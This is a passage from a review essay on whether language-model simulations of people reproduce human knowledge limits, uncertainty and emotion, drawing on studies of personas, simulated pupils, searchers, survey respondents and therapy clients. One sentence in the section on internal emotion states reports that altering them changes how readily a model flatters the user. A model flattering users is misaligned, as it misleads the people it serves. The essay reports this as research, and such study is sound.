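A current language model will almost certainly answer 206 if asked how many bones an adult human has. Dana, a nurse, may well know this too, but a retired bus driver may not. To play him, the model may have to replace the correct answer with a wrong number of the kind people come up with, and it also has to represent how sure he feels. He might be quite confident that the answer is 300, or he might remember 206 from a quiz and doubt his memory.

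The model's uncertainty is therefore different from the persona's. Most research on confidence in language models is about the model's own uncertainty, because users want to know whether to believe its answers. For a simulation, the important comparison is between the persona's doubt and that of people who fit its description.

Steyvers and Peters cite research finding that models translate phrases such as "probably" and "almost certainly" into percentages much as people do. But when a model judges how sure a speaker is from an uncertain statement, it is more likely than a person to mix in its own beliefs about whether the statement is true.

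### Participants who know too much

The best-documented failure is that a persona answers from the model's knowledge. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, reran classic experiments on simulated participants who had only a title and a surname. In some experiments, the participants behaved much as people do. When one player proposed how to split $10 and the other could accept or reject the split, simulated players nearly always accepted half or more and rarely accepted a dollar or less.

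In an earlier study, 52 people gave varying estimates of general-knowledge quantities such as the number of bones in the body. Aher and colleagues put the same questions to models up to GPT-4, released in 2023. On every question, at least half of the participants simulated by each of the three newest models gave exactly the right number. They called this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and found it was worst in larger models with more training as assistants.

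The experiment was meant to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, in which individual errors largely cancel out. In 1907 Francis Galton reported 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median was off by only 9 pounds, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. This effect cannot be reproduced if the simulated participants already know the answer, because there are no errors to cancel. However, the prompts had not told the models that these participants were ignorant, so the result left open whether a fuller description would help.

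In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) tested this using 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils, mostly aged 8 to 11, to 750 questions about short texts. They split the pupils into two halves by class, then simulated every pupil in one half, giving each simulated pupil the same questions. The prompt described a typical fifth-grade pupil and added that the pupil might not always answer correctly.

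The real pupils in that half got 68.7% of the questions right, and the other half got 66.1%. The six models got between 95.6% and 98.5%, with the two newest, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scoring highest. Balog and Bakken then gave the models a limited memory. In one version, the model reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts alone. In another version, the model sees the question first and picks out at most two relevant facts.

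| | Gap in average score | Divergence between score distributions | Correlation in question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other half of the real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.518 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, description only | 28.5 points | 0.713 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, four facts | 3.1 points | 0.086 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, two chosen facts | 23.8 points | 0.470 | 0.45 |
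| GPT-5.4, description only | 28.7 points | 0.732 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, four facts | 12.9 points | 0.188 | 0.22 |

The divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence used earlier for chatbot users, where 0 means identical distributions. Without a memory limit, every model's scores were further from the pupils' scores than random guesses were. Limiting the model to four facts brought its scores much closer to the real ones. Balog and Bakken got about equally good results when they kept four random facts instead of the four most important, so the number of facts mattered more than which ones were kept.

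The last column shows whether the questions that pupils found hard were also hard for the simulation. None of the four-fact simulations beat random guessing on this measure. Guessing probably does well because it fails most often on questions with several boxes to tick, which pupils also found hard. The simulated pupils made about as many mistakes as the real ones, but mostly on different questions.

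Simpler fixes also failed. Telling the models to play a below-average pupil had little effect on one of the two tested, and the other still matched the pupils less well than it did with the memory limit. Randomly changing right answers to wrong ones can match any average score, but the errors then fall on random questions. Balog and Bakken also recorded only whether answers were right. A child who has forgotten a fact may guess, skip the question or feel certain of a wrong answer, and a simulation could get the right score with any mixture of these.

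### Searchers who already know the answer

People use search engines to find things they don't know, so their queries should not contain what they are looking for. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds for simulated searchers. In one of its 100 scenarios, a friend is worried after returning from Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model wrote a query about prion disease that contrasted classic and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob, terms that a worried friend would more plausibly learn from the results.

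The team had 10,835 queries from people who had read only the scenarios, and collected 77,004 from eight models. They flagged a term if it was prominent in the relevant documents but appeared neither in the scenario nor in any human query. Flagged terms made up 7.40% of the meaningful terms in the models' queries and appeared in queries for 97 of the 100 scenarios.

The 7.40% overestimates how much simulated searchers know because it includes two test conditions in which Ma and colleagues deliberately showed the models text or terms from the relevant documents. The average for the other three conditions is about 6.2%. Three human judges also decided that only 45.5% of 220 flagged terms would have required research. Most of the rest were familiar words that people don't think to put in a search box. The flagged terms still gave the models an advantage, since removing them worsened the search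 results more than removing the same number of other words.

Telling the model to avoid unsupported terms reduced the share of queries containing a flagged term from 33.5% with an ordinary prompt to 20.7%. Discarding the flagged queries afterwards worked almost perfectly, but Ma and colleagues needed a record of what real people had typed about the same subject to identify them.

Ma and colleagues also asked language models to judge where the terms came from, a task that involves working out what an ordinary searcher would know. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.21 to 0.37 between models and people, but 0.79 among the models. The models evidently shared a picture of what people know that differed from the judgement of actual people. A model with the wrong picture will also misjudge where a persona should hesitate.

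### Giving way or standing firm

Being contradicted is a test of how firmly someone holds an opinion. Earlier, we saw that one GPT simulator, playing a chatbot user, responded to whether the assistant was right and hardly at all to whether the assistant had disagreed. The numbers in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* show how large the difference was. Among users who replied, 20.5% of real ones pushed back after the assistant challenged their opinion, and 8.2% did so after it agreed with them. For the simulator, both figures were 27.1%. Sorting the same replies by whether an LLM judge considered the assistant's position correct gives the following rates of pushing back:

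| Assistant's reply | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user, wrongly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Agrees with the user, correctly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Agrees with the user, wrongly | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because the crossing takes forever when seen from outside. The assistant agreed, and the user repeated the argument. The simulator, playing the same user, argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold, objecting that the delay is only an effect of the choice of coordinates.

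The judge that labelled replies as wrong was a model from the same family as the simulator, so its labels partly reflect that family's own knowledge. A judge from another company agreed with it only moderately (kappa 0.52). The choice of judge is unlikely to explain the whole gap between real and simulated users after wrong replies, because the gap is so large.

The prompt that limited the simulated users' knowledge restored the human pattern, mainly by making them correct themselves less often. When the assistant agreed with a mistaken opinion, they objected 41.3% of the time, down from 56.6%. When the assistant wrongly challenged them, they objected almost as often as before (52.0%, down from 53.7%), so the simulator still had the knowledge and used it to dispute the assistant's errors.

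### Playing an expert and a layman

Xu and colleagues tested how a persona changes a model's stated confidence. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B answered sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The models played an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and then people of different races, genders and ages. One prompt asked for the answers and another asked how many of the ten would be right.

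All three models gave the expert high estimates and the layman low ones, while accuracy barely changed. However, Xu and colleagues told the model "You are a" layman to get the answers, but described a layman called A and asked how many questions A could answer correctly to get the estimate. Because the prompts differed, the mismatch may not show that a persona's confidence doesn't reflect its ability.

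The low estimate is thus a prediction about someone else, and a sensible one, since a layman would do badly on expert-level physics. The simulated layman's answers are unrealistic because they were nearly as good as the expert's. Simulated pupils also answer too well. If a model can predict that a layman would struggle but cannot reproduce that struggle when it plays him, its confidence estimate may be a more trustworthy guide to the layman than its answers.

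The demographic prompts asked for the estimate in the first person, so they come closer to measuring a persona's own doubt. Llama and Claude became underconfident in every role, and more so when playing women than men. GPT-4o differed little between groups. The findings on race are hard to use because Xu and colleagues describe Asian personas as more confident than others in one place and as underconfident in another. No real people from these groups answered the same questions, so the experiment shows that the description changes the model's confidence, but not whether the change is the right size.

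The models' confidence also depends heavily on how the researcher asks for it. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o got 36% of a set of hard factual questions right. When one prompt asked it to answer a group of questions and estimate its score, the estimate averaged 78%. When the prompt asked only for the estimate, it averaged 25%. At those averages, a persona told to ask for help when its confidence falls below 50% would ask under the second prompt but not the first.

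### Declining to answer

Survey respondents who have no view can usually say so. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared how often real and simulated Americans do this. The survey firm Verasight had polled 1,500 adults in June 2025. Morris gave several OpenAI models each respondent's age, sex, race, education, income, home state and politics, along with the same answer options, including "Don't know/not sure".

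On whether they approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, 3% of people chose "don't know" and almost none of the simulated respondents did. The other question was about an unfamiliar proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes:

| | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

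A majority of the simulated people wanted to limit the rules, but only a minority of the real people did. Even excluding those who didn't know, the real share was 39%.

The lack of "don't know" answers may come partly from the prompt, which asked for the answer "most likely given the question and persona". If every description had a 29% chance of leading to "don't know", that would never be the most likely answer, and even a model with exactly the right percentages would give it 0% of the time. Asking for a probability for each answer would be a fairer test. Other prompts go further, like the one quoted at the start that told the model not to hedge. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, but its study design is open enough for others to repeat.

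People don't always admit ignorance either. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the Americans they asked about a nonexistent "1975 Public Affairs Act" offered an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. So how often people say "don't know" depends on the wording, and a simulated sample would need to respond to the wording in the same way.

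Steyvers and Peters suggest that the models seldom express doubt because developers train assistants partly on people's preferences between replies, and people tend to prefer replies without expressions of uncertainty. But simulated people can also hedge too much, as GPT-4o did in the customer-service comparison. Confident survey answers and over-hedged conversations suggest that how much doubt the model expresses depends on the kind of text it is writing rather than on how much the person it plays would know.

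### Do models monitor themselves at all?

Some researchers argue that language models have no metacognition. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgement into seven stages and name what a language model has instead at each. In place of checking one's own thinking, they list "forced confidence and hallucination". They argue that next-word prediction produces true and false sentences in the same way, and that nothing inside the model tells them apart. If so, larger models would sound better without getting better at noticing their mistakes.

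A model's probabilities can partly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so the claim that nothing tells them apart is false if taken literally. Steyvers and Peters illustrate their review with GPT-3.5, now an old model, whose probabilities gave a sensitivity of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, where chance would be 0.5. The model was also overconfident. Like Ben, it was too sure of most of its answers but tended to be less sure of the weaker ones. Probabilities tend to separate right from wrong answers better than the confidence a model states in words, and larger models generally do better on both calibration and sensitivity.

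The survey by Liu and colleagues, which covers the dispute as of 2026, reports mixed findings. Models' sensitivity is mostly weak to moderate. Some have beaten people at tasks such as judging their own predictions of American football results, but in tests with fewer than 50 examples. People lower their estimates of their performance after doing badly, while models have trouble doing so. When models debated one another, they grew more confident as the debate went on, and both sides could end up highly confident of winning. However, recent models such as GPT-5 can describe how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, which GPT-4o could not.

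Models seem worse at control than at monitoring. Liu and colleagues report that models often don't change their approach even when their internal signals indicate that a question is hard, and that they are poor at deciding whether to keep searching or move on. A simulated Dana may therefore have doubts about a measurement but not fetch the tape measure to check it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that a probability can be informative without being a judgement, just as a thermometer can register a fever without examining the patient. Steyvers and Peters partly agree, since they think people separately assess their own thinking and that models may not do this unless prompted to. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as metacognition, while the existence of a usable signal is fairly well established.

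### Why self-knowledge would not make a persona realistic

Even if researchers settled the dispute and found that a model monitored itself perfectly, its uncertainty might not match a person's. Suppose that people like the bus driver get 40% of the questions on a quiz right and feel 60% sure of their answers. A model that gets 98% right and reports 98% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but it matches neither his accuracy nor his confidence. If it answered at his level and reported 40% confidence, its calibration error would still be zero, but it would be less confident than he is. Only a persona that is right 40% of the time and 60% sure matches him, and a developer who chose models by their calibration scores would reject it because its calibration error is 20 points.

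A simulated person could show realistic doubt even if language models had no metacognition. A program that drew random rows from a spreadsheet of real people's quiz answers, with how sure they were of each, would show the right amount of doubt on those questions without any metacognition. A language model might do something similar for new questions if it had learned enough about when people are sure and how sure they are. Its fairly human reading of words like "probably" suggests it has learned some of this.

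Self-monitoring might still help if a model could tell when an answer came from its own knowledge. It could then check whether the bus driver would know the answer, and hold it back if not. But the model would need an accurate idea of what bus drivers know, and on that subject the models in the search experiment agreed with one another much more than with people.

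## Do simulated people react emotionally as people do?

Dana, the nurse with the broken kettle, reaches the checkout and finds a £6 delivery charge that the shop had not mentioned. If the charge makes her angry, she may close the page and buy from a shop she has never heard of. If it makes her anxious about money, she may stay and switch to the cheapest kettle. A simulation that records only that she is upset cannot predict whether she will leave or stay.

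Psychologists have good evidence that different unpleasant emotions affect choices in different ways. In 2001 Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and preferred safe options, while angry people judged them optimistically and took more chances. They attributed this to the sense of certainty and control that comes with anger but not with fear. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Lerner and other colleagues had almost 1,000 Americans dwell on either their fear or their anger about them. The fearful group expected more danger and planned more precautions than the angry group. A 2020 review by Shannon Wake and colleagues, which pooled dozens of experiments, also linked fear to less risk-taking.

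How long an emotion lasts matters as well as which emotion it is. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe an emotion as longer than a reflex and shorter than a mood. It lasts long enough to shape an episode of behaviour and fades as the situation resolves. Its effect on choices can last longer than the emotion itself. In experiments that Eduardo Andrade and Dan Ariely published in 2009, people who had been made angry rejected more unfair offers of money, and the anger still influenced their choices in similar games after it had worn off.

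A toy model shows why the order of events matters. Suppose that each setback adds one point to Dana's frustration, that 80% of her frustration carries over from one step to the next, and that she leaves when it reaches 2:

$$f_t = 0.8\,f_{t-1} + s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is 1 if something goes wrong at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Three errors in a row take her frustration to 1, 1.8 and 2.44, so she leaves. If the same three errors come five steps apart, her frustration peaks at 1, 1.33 and 1.44, and she finishes her purchase. A simulated Dana who complained once after every error would sound the same in both sessions, and nothing in her complaints would reveal whether she was about to leave.

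### Too cheerful, and seldom cross

Simulated people tend to be too positive. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek hold chatroom conversations, with each participant playing an assigned social role. They compared about 179,000 simulated messages with about 320,000 messages from two collections of chats between paid online workers, using a program called VADER to score how positive or negative each message's wording was.

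In two-person chats, every model was more positive than people were, except OpenAI's o3, which matched one of the two collections of human chats. The simulated participants also used fewer words of disagreement and negation, and fewer emotional words overall.

Bian and colleagues looked for a cause of the models' positivity in two public collections of the preference data developers use to train assistants. On average, the replies people preferred were more positive than the ones they rejected. Training on such preferences could therefore make a model more positive, although the correlation does not prove that it does. The two models built for reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the rest.

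The human chats came from workers paid to talk to a stranger, who had little reason to quarrel, so the gap would probably be wider in a comparison with real arguments. The gap may also grow with the size of the simulated group. When Bian and colleagues ran one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in chatrooms of up to 32 participants, the tone became steadily more positive once there were more than five. They suspect that each participant picks up the agreeable tone of the others. They warn that someone using such a simulation to forecast panic buying in an epidemic might see everyone calmly discussing the shortage.

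*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) gives the most direct measure of how much less frustration simulated users express than people do. In the study, 45 people played a cooking game on their computers with an AI assistant they could message, and simulated users played the same game. A program that matched word patterns found frustration or hostility in 3.2% of the 154 human messages and 0.1% of the 63,512 simulated ones.

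The human share of frustrated messages is based on about five messages. Even if five different players wrote them, the true share could be from about 1% to 7%, and one irritable player could have written them all. Simulated users also sent far more unprompted messages, averaging 11.7 per 100 time steps compared with 0.39 for people. Multiplying each rate by its share of frustrated messages gives roughly one frustrated message per 8,000 steps in both groups. This calculation is rough because the simulated users' 0.1% share is rounded, but it suggests that much of the gap between the shares comes from the simulated users' constant commentary. Almost a quarter of their messages announced their next action, compared with 1.3% of people's.

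Frustrated people may also go quiet. The human players answered 2% of the assistant's messages within ten time steps, while the simulated users answered 79%. Some players were silent because their hands were busy, but a cook who is fed up with an assistant can also ignore it, and a count of angry words misses this.

Simulated users in the same study did disagree with the assistant, correcting it in 17.1% of their messages, against 21.4% for people. Those described as having little trust in AI disputed its claims in 36.7% of messages, against 9.3% for trusting ones. The figures for people were similar (30.1% and 8.7%), but the comparison between the human groups is partly circular because Zheng and colleagues sorted people into trust groups by auditing their conversations. Simulated users seem able to say that the assistant is wrong, but they rarely lose their temper with it. The customer-service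 comparison on tau-bench supports this, since people there accused the assistant of being useless or unreasonable more often than simulators did.

### How feelings rise and fade

A simulation could have the right amount of emotion overall but in the wrong places. Therapy sessions are a good place to check this, because a client's feelings are meant to change during the hour. In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) transcribed 76 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy from public video sites. This therapy helps clients notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. The researchers kept the 58 sessions about anxiety, self-esteem or relationships, and drew ten sets of 58 conversations about the same problems from CACTUS, a large collection of therapy dialogues written by LLMs.

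The study used a dictionary that scores each word from −1 to 1 for valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how agitated) and dominance (how much in control). Averaging the scores over a ten-word window that moves one word at a time turns each session into a curve called an emotional arc.

Over whole sessions, arousal varied much more in the real conversations than in the simulated ones, with an effect size of 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. The result is less clear for clients alone. Real clients' arousal varied more than simulated clients' when all ten comparisons were taken together, but the difference was significant in only six of them. Real clients' valence, if anything, varied slightly less. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that simulated clients are emotionally flat.

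Simulated clients differed most clearly from real ones in how quickly they recovered from a shift in emotional valence. They returned to their usual level faster in all ten comparisons, with an effect size of 0.4. The simulation therefore has too little of the carry-over that the 80% represents in the toy model.

Wang and colleagues also correlated the arcs of different sessions. For client valence, the average correlation between a real and a simulated session was 0.014, which they read as a failure to imitate real emotional courses. But the correlation between two real sessions was 0.015, so even a perfect simulation would have scored about zero. The correlation between two simulated sessions, 0.215, is more informative because it shows that simulated clients followed a common course to some extent, unlike real clients.

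The dictionary method is crude because it gives "terrified" the same score in "I was terrified" and "I'm no longer terrified". The real sessions are transcribed speech, while the simulated ones are written text. People whose therapy appears on a public video site are also not typical clients.

*VicSim* (Li, Liu and Huang, 2025) used chat logs from 2018 and 2019 in which university students and staff texted safety dispatchers about thefts, noise, drugs and similar problems. These messages were not written for an audience. According to an emotion classifier, people typically expressed their negative feelings by about 40% of the way through the conversation. GPT-4, given a summary of the incident and the chat so far, did not follow this pattern. Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, came closer after training on the logs, with most of the negative emotion in its messages appearing in the first 60%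 of the conversation. Both models date from 2023, and a current model might do better than GPT-4.

Training improved the timing of emotion more than the amount. When the trained model wrote several messages in a row, it used about twice as many positive words as people did (0.74 against 0.35 on average) and more negative ones (0.27 against 0.17). Its messages were also longer, at 15 to 17 words against 10, which could account for most of the extra negative words but not all of the extra positive ones. Li and colleagues observe that people tend to express a feeling at one point in a message and then concentrate on the details, whereas the model kept adding emotional words as the message grew.

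In one chat, a person kept awake by a singing neighbour asked whether anyone was coming. The dispatcher promised to tell the officers, and the person replied, "Excellent, thank you". At the same point, the trained model generated a message complaining that twenty minutes had passed and expressing growing frustration. This happened because the incident summary in its prompt covered the whole conversation, including frustration that the real person expressed only later. When a summary names an emotion without indicating when it began, the model can express it too early. User simulators that receive a finished goal before their first message have the same fault.

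The model also expressed negative emotion in 68% of the messages in which it invented details missing from the summary, compared with 22% of people's messages that departed from the summary as much. This could be a problem in dispatcher training, since trainees might learn to associate distress with made-up facts.

Human raters could not reliably tell the trained model's messages from real ones, though they rated GPT-4's as more machine-like. Some explained that they did not know how people write in urgent or emotional situations. This is a reason to check simulated emotion against records as well as people's impressions.

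### One kind of guilt

Two people who both feel guilty may be in different states, depending on how they judge what happened. One may think she could have held her tongue instead of snapping at a friend, while the other may think he could have done nothing about a crash that injured his passenger and left him unhurt. Psychologists call these judgments appraisals. They include how pleasant a situation was, how much effort it required, and who was responsible. Lerner and Keltner also use appraisals, of certainty and control, to explain fear and anger.

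*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) measures how much appraisals vary within a single emotion. The researchers wrote 270 everyday situations for 15 emotions and told participants which emotion they had felt in each. Seventy-two Americans each rated 30 of the situations on 17 appraisals, from 1 to 11. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated all 270.

The models rated situations with the same emotion more similarly than people did, and situations with different emotions less similarly. A program used to identify the emotion from the ratings alone scored 0.26 for people and between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models, where 1 is perfect. The models also resembled one another more than random groups of people did. The newest models tested separated the emotions most clearly.

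Some of the variety in people's ratings comes from disagreement and carelessness. Between three and four people rated each situation, and they agreed only modestly, so the study compares one model with a mixture of people. When the researchers split each person's situations into two halves, individual differences in one half reappeared in the other (a correlation of 0.66), which suggests that the mixture was more than noise. A simulated sample should contain such differences too. Giving the models different nationalities barely changed the structure of their ratings. Giving them strong personality traits added variety, but the traits that added the most moved the ratings further from people's.

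A model that treats all guilt alike understates the differences between situations. This is a separate problem from the narrow range of answers to a single situation described earlier. Suppose that people on average rate their control at 9 for snapping at the friend and 2 for the crash, while a model's average ratings are 7 and 6. Raising the temperature would spread the model's answers around 7 and 6, but the two averages would stay just as close together.

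Base models may not help either, though they do help with narrow answers. When the researchers traced Olmo 3 7B through its training, the variety within each emotion was already low when the model had only learned to predict text. The distances between emotions grew later, mostly when training moved on to text rich in reasoning. Assistant training then made the model more confident in each number it gave but hardly changed how it organised the emotions. These results come from one family of small models, so they may not hold for others.

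The study also asked people and models which appraisals best separate two emotions, and compared their answers with the appraisals that separated those emotions in their ratings. The two rankings agreed to some extent for the models (a rank correlation of up to 0.55), but hardly at all for people (0.06). A simulated customer's explanation of why she is annoyed rather than disappointed will therefore tend to match her own ratings, while a real customer's mostly won't. The study did not test choices, so it doesn't show whether uniform appraisals produce uniform behaviour. But if people act on their sense of control and certainty, simulated customers who all appraise anger in the same way will probably also respond to it in the same way.

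### Can an emotion in the prompt change later answers?

Emotional text appears to affect what a model does next, as well as how it sounds. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about 100 words on something that made them anxious, then placed these texts before questions to six models. All six scored higher on a standard anxiety questionnaire after an anxious text than after a text about a neutral fact.

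The models then took a test of social bias. One question described a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a taxi on a phone, and asked which of them was uncomfortable with it. The text does not give the answer, so choosing either person counts as biased. Leaving aside adjustments for particular models, the fitted equation was

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{biased})}{1 - P(\text{biased})} = \alpha + 0.62\,A + 0.71\,N + 0.08\,Q,$$

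where $A$ is 1 after an anxious text, $N$ is 1 after a neutral text, and $Q$ is the model's score on the anxiety questionnaire after reading that text. Since $e^{0.71} \approx 2.0$ and $e^{0.62} \approx 1.9$, putting any text in front of the question roughly doubled the odds of a biased answer, whether or not the text was anxious. Texts that raised the anxiety score more did go with more bias, but the effect was small ($p = 0.02$). GPT-4 and Claude 1 did not show it, possibly because the test had been in their training data. The experiment is real evidence that anxious wording can affect an unrelated answer, though its title makes the effect sound larger than it was.

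Newer evidence is similarly mixed. *Too Categorical to be Human* cites research in which emotional cues in the prompt changed models' decisions in strategic games. In the 19-study test of digital twins, a writing exercise meant to change people's mood had a stronger effect on the twins than on their human counterparts. So emotion in the text can affect a model's decisions as well as the emotion it expresses, but the size of the effect does not match people's.

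None of this work tests whether the emotion lasts. Coda-Forno and colleagues put the anxious text directly before each question, and the models answered without an assigned persona. Comparing fear with anger would be a better test, because the two should shift judgements of risk in opposite directions, and a model that merely became more erratic after any emotional text would not show that pattern. Researchers could have people and personas write about something frightening, infuriating or dull, do an unrelated task for a while, and then judge some risks. The risks would have to differ from those in Lerner's experiments, since a model may have been trained on the published results.

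### Emotions inside the model

According to the review in *Too Categorical to be Human*, researchers have also traced emotion concepts to particular layers, neurons and directions in a model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. When researchers alter these states directly, the emotion in the model's text changes while its subject matter stays the same. Other behaviour can change too, such as how readily the model flatters the user. This is stronger evidence than a prompt experiment, because the text that the model reads stays the same.

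*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) urges caution about calling such states emotions. Human writing already contains detailed relations between fear, anger, joy and shame, and a model trained to predict that writing will learn them. A state inside the model can affect its behaviour without the model feeling anything, and may represent a character's or the user's fear. To show that the model itself had emotions, researchers would need to find states that track the model's own history and circumstances, beyond what it learned from human text.

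A simulated nurse's anger has to affect her choices at the same times and to the same degree as a real nurse's would, but whether the model itself feels anything makes no difference to the forecast. An actor can likewise train call-centre staff by playing an angry caller while feeling calm. Even if a model did feel something, its simulated customers might still cancel their orders at the wrong moment, because its feelings might differ from those of the people it portrays.

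Goldenberg and Gross also set aside the question of feeling and ask what emotions do. In people, an emotion helps to interpret a situation and then reorganises the response to it. Fear, for instance, narrows attention to the threat and speeds up decisions about it. They grant that models do some of this interpreting, but argue that models don't reorganise their responses. The network performs the same fixed sequence of computations whatever its input, so an emotional cue affects the next word in the same way as any other text. They also doubt that a model's consistent internal pattern for fear resembles the human state, because researchers have found no uniform brain pattern for each emotion.

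Goldenberg and Gross's argument is weaker on attention than it seems. The structure of a language model's computations is fixed, but the weight it gives each earlier word depends on the text, so an alarming sentence could draw weight away from the rest. Goldenberg and Gross offer no measurements that rule this out. An emotional reaction could also persist, since an outburst stays in the text and can influence every later step.

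Researchers could test the decision-speed part of the claim on simulated people by using the amount of text a reasoning model writes before it answers as a stand-in for response time. If fear works in a persona as it does in a person, a frightened persona should reason more briefly about a threat than a calm one and spend a smaller share of its reasoning on anything else. Both effects should weaken once the threat has passed.

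## Can built-in states, training on human records or statistical correction close the gap?

A language model's only record of Dana's mood is the text in its context. Some researchers have therefore written software that tracks a simulated person's state. Others train models on what real users wrote, or leave the simulated people unchanged and use real data to correct the results.

### Storing a mood as numbers

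*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small town in which 25 characters go about a twelve-hour day. Each character's mood consists of three numbers between −1 and 1, for pleasure, arousal (how energised they feel) and dominance (how much in control they feel). All three start at zero.

After each exchange in a conversation, a language model estimates how much it changed both speakers' mood scores. In one example, Tom, a shopkeeper, gossips with John, a pharmacist, about a neighbour Tom dislikes who may run for mayor. Over four exchanges, Tom's pleasure score rises from 0.22 to 0.72, while John's falls from 0.22 to −0.07. After a character has experienced enough important events, the model also reviews their memories and adjusts their mood again.

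Between events, the mood fades. If $s(t)$ is any of the three numbers at time $t$, measured in minutes, then

$$s(t + \Delta t) = s(t) \cdot 2^{-\Delta t / 120}.$$

Tom's pleasure would drop to 0.36 after two quiet hours and to 0.18 after four.

To put the mood into words, the program then finds the three closest matches among 264,705 podcast clips whose emotions human annotators had rated and named. A language model combines these names with the character's profile and recent memories into a short description of how the character feels, which goes into the prompt. The program also stores an emotion with each memory, so recalling a quarrel also retrieves the unpleasant feeling stored with it.

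The podcast clips are the only human data in this chain, and they supply names for moods. They contain nothing about how far an insult lowers a person's pleasure or how long the effect lasts. A language model estimates the size of each change, and the designers chose one half-life, 120 minutes, for fear, anger and contentment in every character. Real people differ in how quickly their emotions change. In 2010 Peter Kuppens and colleagues reported that emotions change more slowly in people with depression or low self-esteem.

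Sentipolis has no variable for tiredness. The closest substitute is low arousal, but the fading rule would return an exhausted Dana to neutral within a few hours even if she stayed awake and kept shopping.

Fu and colleagues compared the town with a version that had no stored moods. Three language models judged the conversations on scales from 0 to 10. With GPT-5.2 playing the characters and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, stored moods raised emotional continuity from 2.1 to 6.7 and believability from 4.4 to 8.1. With GPT-4o-mini playing the characters, they lowered believability by 7% to 26%, depending on the judge, possibly because a smaller model overacts when given a description of its character's feelings. Linguists who rated some of the conversations broadly agreed with the Claude judge.

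These scores show that the characters' emotions made sense to a reader, but not that they rise and fade as people's do. The characters also broke social rules slightly more often when they had moods. Fu and colleagues count this as a sign of realism, but they give no figure for how often real neighbours break such rules, so it could equally be a fault. They also warn against using the results for real decisions, because nobody has validated them against real populations.

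### A network of causes

Some psychiatrists think of a disorder as a set of symptoms that cause and sustain one another. An anxious patient, for example, avoids talking about his problems, becomes isolated and grows more anxious. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated patients on this idea. Each patient has a network that links outside events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and physical sensations, with arrows showing which of these trigger or reinforce others.

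The system consists of two small models. The "Observer" turns a patient's profile into a network, and the "Actor" uses that network to play the patient. Some links in the network are marked as hidden until the conversation brings them out. After a practice session with a simulated therapist, the Observer reconstructs a network from the transcript alone. The closer this network is to the original, the more the training favours that kind of conversation.

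The human material comes from 516 published psychotherapy case reports. GPT-5 expanded each report into six profiles and wrote the networks the Observer learned from. Clinicians decided which links a patient might not notice. The Actor learned to talk from simulated therapy sessions, so its training rewards conversations that express the network, without any check that a real patient's conversation would express it the same way.

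Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each described a patient with a condition they knew, then interviewed four simulated versions of that patient for 15 minutes each, without knowing which system was which. SimAI's patients received the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5. One participant praised the short, exhausted answers of a severely depressed patient, such as "Numb" and "Not sure". SimAI scored lower for staying in role, at 3.87 compared with 4.47 for the best of the other systems. Li, Narang and their co-authors suspect that the evaluators saw plausible variation in behaviour as inconsistency.

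An automatic test judged by GPT-5 gives a rough idea of what the network adds. Authenticity was 3.7 for an ordinary model given only the profile, 4.0 when it also received a network, and 4.3 for the full system. SimAI also produced more varied patients from the same short profile than its rivals, but the study does not report how much real patients with that profile vary. The team states that the ratings do not establish that the networks match what drives real patients' behaviour.

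### Changing the model from inside

A prompt that tells a model to play a forgetful patient is one part of the text the model reads. Activation steering instead changes the numbers the model computes as it writes. *Beyond Prompt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to simulate patients who have problems with memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning or social understanding.

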